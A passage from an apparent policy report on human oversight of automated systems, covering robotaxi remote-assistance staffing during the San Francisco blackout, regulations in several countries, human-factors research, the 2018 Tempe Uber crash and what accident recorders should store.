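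The senator's office considers these delays a serious danger and criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly for this reason. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines probably matters little. Aurora (2026) and the other companies described their systems in letters to the senator, and Waymo gave the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds". The assistant must spend most of that time reading and deciding, which a faster link cannot shorten.

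Every company except Tesla says its staff never drive the cars. Tesla says in its letter that staff can take direct control as a last resort, but only once the car has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets US staff move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road, but says it has used the tool only in training. Moving a car a few metres at walking pace is much safer than leaving it in fast traffic, so a total ban on teleoperation would be a mistake.

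### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for dangers that the vehicle can detect by itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits.

The protection is weaker when the vehicle requests help because it cannot interpret the scene. The senator's office cites a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The path past a stopped bus may be physically clear, so a check for obstacles can miss the mistake. The heating plant's valve robot has the same weakness. It can refuse an order to drive into a fitter, but if it asks whether a damp patch is a leak and the supervisor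 wrongly says no, it has no better information to correct the answer.

### How many robots one person can serve

The usual formula, which researchers call fan-out, compares the time a robot runs unaided with the time each intervention takes:

N = (T_a + T_h) ÷ T_h

N is the number of robots one person can serve, T_a is the average time a robot runs alone between requests, and T_h is the time a person spends on each request, including the time to understand the scene.

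Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles and each request for help takes a person 30 seconds. If each vehicle makes one request an hour, one person can serve 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 vehicles, so the fleet keeps 25 people busy. If each vehicle makes a request every five minutes, one person can serve only 300 ÷ 30 = 10 vehicles, so the fleet needs 300 people, twelve times as many.

A company with 25 people to handle an average of 25 open requests would still have long queues, because requests come in clusters. If vehicles send requests independently and at random, the number of open requests typically varies by about 5, the square root of its average. With 35 people on duty, open requests would outnumber staff only about 2% of the time.

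Small fleets need more staff per vehicle. A fleet of 120 vehicles keeps one person busy on average, but needs three on duty to reach the same 2%, or one person per 40 vehicles. The large fleet needs one per 86. A single legal ratio for all fleets would therefore be too strict for large fleets or too lax for small ones.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Tesla describes shifts with about 7.5 hours of active work, or 37.5 hours over five days, so each seat needs at least 4.5 employees. The 35 seats in the example would need nearly 160 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

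### Waymo's staffing figures

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) is the public version of what the company told the senator. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Each agent answers a request and then returns to a pool to wait for the next one, rather than watching particular cars.

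Waymo declined in its letter to disclose its ratio of remote agents to vehicles, calling it confidential, but its own figures imply about 43 vehicles per agent. The true ratio may differ because some cars are parked at any given time and the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and towing. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help, which would be more useful than the ratio.

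Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would be misleading, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests the cars make and the number for which they wait for an answer. The second number determines how many staff the fleet needs. Motional's partial answer shows how quickly the work can change. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share has since fallen to about 6% as its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

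If each request for help takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. That is more than enough for 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour, which make 50 requests a minute in total. But if every car starts asking after every five minutes of operation and stands still until it gets an answer, the 70 people can serve each car only once every 21 minutes. In that time, the car drives for four and a half minutes, waits for 16 minutes and gets help for half a minute, so about three quarters of the fleet is standing in the road at any moment.

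### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

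In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In those 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car.

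Even at the minimum of two minutes each, those stops total 53 hours. Some had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

By the formula, this could easily happen. If 829 cars each made one 30-second request every five minutes, they would keep 83 people busy. Waymo had only 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later, and those agents also had to serve other cities. The real request rate is secret, so this is only an illustration, but its assumptions are not extreme, since a taxi in a city centre can easily meet a traffic light every minute.

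Waymo tells the senator that its agents only give advice, which a car may use or reject. But according to its filing, cars that had asked for confirmation at the dark traffic lights waited until an agent dealt with the request, so they had a human in the loop for that action. Having too few staff therefore leaves junctions blocked when cars wait for an answer, whereas it only reduces the amount of advice when advice is optional.

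### Effects on the emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of these incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

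Three incidents held up the fire department:

- At 2:20 pm, a Waymo car blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55.
- At 5:32 pm, the city reported a fire near Grant Avenue and told driverless car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car later blocked one of the crews. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

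The incident at the substation happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the surge cannot explain it. Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable problems in the early hours of the outage is therefore too favourable.

The hotline failed at the same time as the remote assistance. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Their calls to the hotline lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A hotline that fails on busy days is of little use to dispatchers, because the event that stops the cars also keeps the emergency services busy.

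Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them can require moving a particular car first, which is hard when each remote agent in a pool sees one car's request and then moves on to an unrelated one. A large fleet therefore also needs someone who monitors the whole street.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there ask less often about dark traffic lights. An internal alert now warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

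Reducing requests is the right priority. By the formula, halving requests helps about as much as doubling the staff, and it works immediately in every city. But the blackout setting addresses only the kind of emergency that has already occurred. An earthquake would bring down walls, break water mains and send crowds into the streets, and cars might send requests about all of these at once. The earthquake could also damage the mobile network that carries the requests.

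A more general solution is to decide what a robot does when no remote operator answers. A driverless taxi that has waited a minute at a traffic light without power could turn right and park, if the way is clear. Waymo's cars already look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, and a very long wait for an operator has much the same effect.

The heating company's valve robot needs such a rule too. Suppose its maker supervises robots in 500 plants from one centre. Each robot makes four requests a day and each request takes three minutes to check, which keeps about four people busy around the clock. In a severe cold spell, when pipes freeze and pressure alarms go off, each robot might make a request every half hour, which would take 50 people. The maker will not keep 50 people on standby for a cold spell, so the robot should send any request left unanswered for 30 seconds to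 the plant's own control room, where the supervisor can also see the pressure gauges.

### A mass stoppage in Wuhan

Like San Francisco, the Chinese city of Wuhan has had a stoppage. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that Baidu's driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 vehicles had stopped. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, and China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

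The police blamed a "system failure", a term that leaves the cause unclear. If the cars' shared software or servers failed, extra assistants would not have prevented the stoppage, because an assistant can only help a car that can act on the answer. A company whose cars can all fail together also needs people on the ground who can reach and move them quickly. If each car took 20 minutes to reach and move, ten two-person crews would need more than three hours to clear a hundred cars.

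### California's rules

In the United States, no federal standard covers remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

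California has gone furthest. It approved new rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. The details are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which distinguishes two jobs:

- A remote driver performs any part of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. This person needs a state permit, a driving licence held for at least three years and a good record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.
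- A remote assistant gives advice or new goals, or tells the car to stop safely. This person needs a valid driving licence, and the company must train and certify the assistant for each type of request.

Both must be able to immobilise the car and to move it, or let others move it, as emergency officials direct. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements to fleets in commercial service.

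The rule for assistants does not specify which country must issue the licence. Markey's office objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold only local licences. The objection has some merit, since rules such as those on school buses differ between countries. But most people took their driving test once, often decades ago, so a recent test on the exact question an assistant must answer would be better evidence of competence. California's certification for each type of request is closer to such a test than a licence from any country is.

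Since 1 July 2026, a company that applies to test driverless cars must certify that its staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and that those who answer know the car's situation. It must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. At the Grant Avenue fire, a two-minute limit would have expired at 5:34 pm, nine minutes before the dispatcher had to call the hotline.

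These limits apply only to the company's response to officials. California sets no deadline for answering a car's request and no minimum number of staff. The company only has to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, and to report average and maximum delays on the link. It could therefore answer every emergency call in ten seconds while its cars wait at junctions for 15 minutes. The two-minute rule also limits only how long the company takes to send the instruction, which a car stuck behind another car cannot carry out.

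### Other legal designs

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. The law also requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, a safeguard that American companies only promise. The supervisor must contact passengers immediately after such a stop, but the law sets no limit in seconds.

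A 2022 German ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as training and a driving licence. An engineer may understand a fault message better, but most requests in the American letters concern blocked lanes and confusing road layouts, for which driving experience is more useful. The requirement also makes it expensive to keep spare staff for a surge in requests.

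Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company licensed as an operator to oversee journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, and to detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves the details of staffing, training and response times to regulations. Giving these duties to the company is sensible because it can redesign its software or hire more people, which an individual supervisor with 200 requests in the queue cannot do. But the Act gives little protection until the regulations contain figures that an inspector can check.

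UN rules on automated driving set out what a manufacturer must show about a vehicle and its safety management to get the vehicle approved. They leave the licensing of control rooms to each country, so approval does not show that the vehicle's operator has enough staff.

Under the ordinary US rules for small drones (Part 107), a pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules (Part 108) for flights beyond sight. The proposal would make the company responsible. An operations supervisor would be in charge of overall safety, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and be able to intervene. One coordinator could handle several drones, and company training would replace the individual pilot certificate.

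| Rules | Who must be available | How fast | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds for emergency calls, two minutes to redirect the fleet | Driving licence and certification for each type of request |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Immediately, with no figure | Technical qualification, training and driving licence |
| Britain | A licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
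| US drones, Part 107 | One pilot per drone, with the drone in sight | At all times during the flight | FAA pilot certificate |
| US drones, proposed Part 108 | A flight coordinator, under an operations supervisor | Able to intervene during the flight | Training by the company |

A drone can't wait for help as long as a car can, because it uses up its battery staying in the air. If the battery lasts 30 minutes, a 16-minute wait for remote help could force the drone down. A delivery company therefore has to program each drone to return or land by itself before the battery runs low, regardless of the legal rules on coordinators. Ground vehicles would also benefit from similar automatic fallbacks.

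San Francisco has asked California to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. This would address the cause of the stoppage better than a fixed ratio or a degree requirement. A regulator could have each company simulate a blackout across its whole service area and report how many requests its cars make per minute, how long the cars wait for a response, and where they stand while waiting. Waymo says it has already planned for the next blackout, so such a test should add little work for it.

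## How well human supervisors perform

Even when a control room has enough staff, the person who answers has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act in time. Nearly every oversight duty is based on the assumption that a competent person can do this. Experiments and accident reports going back to the 1940s show that people often can't, especially when the machine rarely fails.

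### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

The classic account comes from a psychologist who studied industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Several things make this hard:

- Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects. That operator also can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.
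- Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
- The operator has no feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to build up that feel.
- Takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, so they call for more skill than ordinary operation does.

A supervisor who used to send fitters to close valve 12 every month knew how fast the pressure should drop afterwards. Five years after the robot took over the job, a newer supervisor may never have seen a manual closure, but still has to recognise when the robot closes the valve incorrectly.

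Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer uses more readings than a person can process, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge draws on earlier studies and plant experience rather than a new experiment. She describes an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This was reasonable, since practice was the only way for operators to stay able to take over.

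### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge, citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour if little happens. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

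These results are less severe than Bainbridge's wording suggests, since the volunteers caught nearly three quarters of the jumps. But the jumps came every two or three minutes on average, whereas the heating plant has a real leak once every 100 days. Even if a supervisor caught leaks as reliably as Mackworth's volunteers caught jumps, they would be useful as a second safeguard but unacceptable as the only one.

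Bainbridge proposes using an automatic audible alarm to monitor the system, although someone must then notice if the alarm itself fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. If a pump slowly wears out and the controller compensates by running it faster, the pressure looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. CISA's advice that AI should "fail gracefully" fits this only if the supervisor's screen clearly shows that something has failed.

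### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias affects trained professionals as well as beginners. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament, with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI.

That figure is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it doesn't show that the AI did harm. If AI advice reduced 100 errors to 60, patients would be better off overall, but about 27 of the remaining 60 would come from automation bias, and human oversight is supposed to catch those errors.

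People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. After hundreds of false alarms, the heating plant's supervisor could easily do the same.

### People and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) highlights that combining them reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in creative ones. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not.

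A person supervising an AI can produce worse results than the AI alone. Suppose an AI makes 90 correct decisions out of 100, and a person alone would make 80. The person overrules the AI 15 times, correcting five errors but reversing ten correct decisions. Together they get 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI. To improve on the AI, the person has to know when it is wrong, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task.

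Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares each combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better. If the AI in the example improved to 95 correct decisions and the combination to 89, the shortfall would grow from five to six even though the combination made more correct decisions than before.

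Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight because it ignores how serious each error is. A supervisor who blocks ten harmless valve closures and one that would have burst a boiler lowers average accuracy but is well worth having.

### Taking back control of a vehicle

A supervisor who has noticed a problem still needs time to take over. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a US accident report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes an ordinary takeover earlier in the same trip. The self-driving test car alerted its operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then adds 14 metres.

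Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over from automation. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control on a motorway when nothing was urgent. At 50 km/h, a car travels 26 metres in the shortest of those times and 357 metres in the longest. Drivers would probably respond faster in an emergency, but designers have to plan for slow responses as well as average ones.

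The patrol robot is much slower than a car, but it still covers 4.5 metres in three seconds. All these times are measured from a request or an alert. If the machine gives neither, the person has to spot the danger first.

### The seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

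| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
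| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

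Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to use that second to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision entirely, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how much the delay increased the speed of impact. When the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 43 miles per hour. On that road it could brake at 0.92 g, enough to stop within about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to take full effect, the car would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour, instead of 39.

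The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. By the time the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres away and needed about 20 metres to stop, even with instant full braking.

While the car was moving on public roads, the autonomous Uber's backup driver had looked down 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers gave a different account, saying she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

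### Uber's part in the crash

Uber's decisions made inattention more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

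Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow substantially.

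The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Complacency explains only part of her behaviour, because she also broke the rules by streaming a show on duty. But a company that asks many people to watch a self-driving car for months should expect some of them to break such a rule, and should have a second safeguard.

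The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and phased out the braking delay. It also changed its radars' frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which shows that at least the radar conflict had been solvable.

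### Prosecution and blame

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a county attorney from outside the Phoenix area, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In her letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee, while the prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only".

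Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish uses aircraft autopilots to explain the mechanism. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, investigators conclude that the autopilot worked and the pilot erred, even when the handover was the weak point.

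In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

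The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island followed a similar pattern. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave them the wrong impression.

Elish acknowledges that operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish studies public perceptions in a few well-known cases, so the paper does not show how common moral crumple zones are.

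Tempe only partly fits the idea. The operator had working brakes and probably enough time to use them, so she had more control than the Air France pilots had after their instruments failed. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person held criminally liable, even though the accident report named failings by a company and a state.

The heating company could unintentionally put its supervisor in the same position. If the supervisor approves the wrong closure at 3 am based on one line on a screen, people will remember the supervisor's approval rather than the screen's designer.

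### Oversight on paper

Some legal scholars think weak oversight rules can be worse than none. Ben Green, in a 2022 article quoted by Wilson and colleagues, argues that policies on government algorithms assume people can oversee them effectively, without evidence that they can. In his view, the policies then give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and a way to avoid responsibility for the harm. A heating company could similarly justify buying an unreliable leak detector because "the supervisor checks every closure".

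Some laws even encourage nominal human involvement. Wilson and colleagues note that important safeguards in EU data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated processing, so a company may avoid them by adding a person. Ohio's proposed exemption for AI that carries out human decisions could have a similar effect on the oversight of infrastructure.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the problem to the lists engineers have drawn up since 1951 of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume that adding a person to the process will combine human flexibility with machine speed, but the combination also has weaknesses that neither has alone, such as fading skills and bad handovers. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system. They use the 2021 draft of the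 EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act's duty to appoint competent people with authority addresses part of their criticism, but Article 14 still mostly lists what one person should be able to do.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, makes a similar criticism of EU technology law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who approves every decision without real judgement is not an overseer, and that a person on the loop who can monitor the system effectively may provide better oversight. Requiring human approval each time the valve robot closes a valve is therefore not necessarily the stricter rule.

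These criticisms don't justify removing the supervisor. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life, even though the software failed.

### Defining the job and testing it

Crootof and colleagues first ask lawmakers to define the human supervisor's role. The supervisor might be there to correct errors, keep the service going when the machine fails, slow a process down or take responsibility for the result. Each role needs different support. To correct the robot's errors, the heating plant's supervisor needs a pressure gauge that works independently of the robot. To restore the heat after a failure, the staff need practice with the handwheel. Defining the role takes little effort and can reveal a bad design early, but there is no direct evidence that it prevents accidents.

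*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that a human supervisor must meet to be effective: enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The Tempe operator could brake and could have seen the road, but was not paying attention. That arrangement would have passed a check of only the first two conditions.

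Testing the person and the machine together would reveal more than testing them separately. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests measuring whether oversight makes harm rarer and less severe, after counting any new risks that the person's interventions create.

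The heating company could stage wrong requests during ordinary shifts, with the valves disconnected from the robot's commands, and count how many the supervisor refuses. If the supervisor refuses 29 in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the supervisor would miss fewer than one in ten. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would require 299 refusals in a row, or almost six years at one test a week. The company also has to stage real leaks, because a supervisor who refuses everything would pass the first test.

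Airports already use a version of this method. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. The tests also give screeners something to find, which may help them stay alert. But Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increases its failures, so the company should reveal each staged request immediately afterwards.

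Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, doubts that regulators can verify a supervisor's ability to override an AI, and would instead rely on a provider's binding promise to pay if things go wrong. Staged requests test that ability more directly. They don't yet have a record of preventing robot accidents, but unlike a written policy, they would quickly show a company whether its own arrangement works.

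### Setting limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address AI systems that take many small steps towards a goal. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using one, while reviewing the overall pattern may come too late. They propose that, before the system acts, a person set rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, then inspect the results and revise the rules. The person still intervenes during operation when one of those conditions is met.

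Besides listing the valves the robot may close without approval, the heating company might set a pressure above which the robot must call the supervisor. Baum and colleagues identify several points where this can fail. The company might choose the wrong limits, a programmer might enter valve 21 instead of valve 12, the robot might not obey the limits, or nobody might inspect the results properly.

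Their paper gives a philosophical account and does not test the method. The evidence for simple physical limits is much better. The Volvo simulations and the track test show that automatic braking can prevent a collision while the person is looking elsewhere. Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

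This evidence does not cover dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, a pressure limit will not stop a robot from closing a valve that a fitter has temporarily connected to a different pipe.

### Lessons from railways and nuclear plants

Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where the law has successfully regulated people and machines together. Many locomotives have an alerter, which sounds if the driver has not touched a control for a while and applies the brakes if the driver still does not respond. US law also limits train crews' working hours. US reactor operators need a licence and must pass an operating test every year.

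An alerter would help if the heating plant's supervisor fell asleep, but it cannot detect whether someone who presses the button is paying attention. Uber's later monitoring of its operators comes closer to measuring attention.

Regular practice addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, train on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways to diagnose problems as well as fixed responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

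There is more experience with these measures than with the newer proposals, because railways and nuclear plants have used them for decades. But these industries also changed their equipment, procedures and management during that time, so their safety records can't show how much any one measure helped.

A heating company with one robot can't afford a full replica of a control room, as a reactor's owner can. The company can still hold a monthly drill without the robot, in which the supervisor has to diagnose a staged leak from the plant's gauges.

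## Records, accident reports and disclosure

Investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the Tempe crash because Uber's car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified it and when the operator turned the wheel. In the Robohub article, Winfield names five groups that need different information about a robot: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society. A person with a care robot should be able to ask it "why did you just do that?" and get a clear answer, while a certifier needs test results. Investigators' needs are the hardest to plan for because nobody knows in advance which moments will matter.

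### What a recorder should hold

Suppose the heating plant's second robot closes valve 21 at 3 am instead of valve 12. An investigator would need six kinds of data, all with times:

- sensor data, such as the image of the valve's tag and the positions of the arm's joints
- the software's conclusions and decisions, such as "leak at pump 4, close valve 12"
- the commands sent to the motors, and the movements that followed
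- every human command, with the name of the person who gave it
- who was in control at each moment: the robot, the supervisor or a fitter with a hand-held unit
- the version of each program and model, and settings such as the speed limit

Together, these records let an investigator tell apart causes that look the same from outside. If the image clearly shows "21" but the software read "12", perception failed. If the software requested closing valve 21 and the supervisor approved it, the fault lies in the diagnosis or the check.

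The control room's clock and the robot's clock also have to be synchronized. If the control room recorded a stop command at 3:12:05 and the robot recorded the start of the closure at 3:12:04, the supervisor seems to have been a second late. But if the two clocks can differ by two seconds, the supervisor may have sent the command in time and the robot may have failed to act on it.

A record of who was in control can mislead if it covers only the moment of impact. In Tempe, the software disengaged 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so such a record would show that a human was in control. UN rules on automated lane keeping address this by requiring a separate memory that stores every activation, takeover request and takeover.

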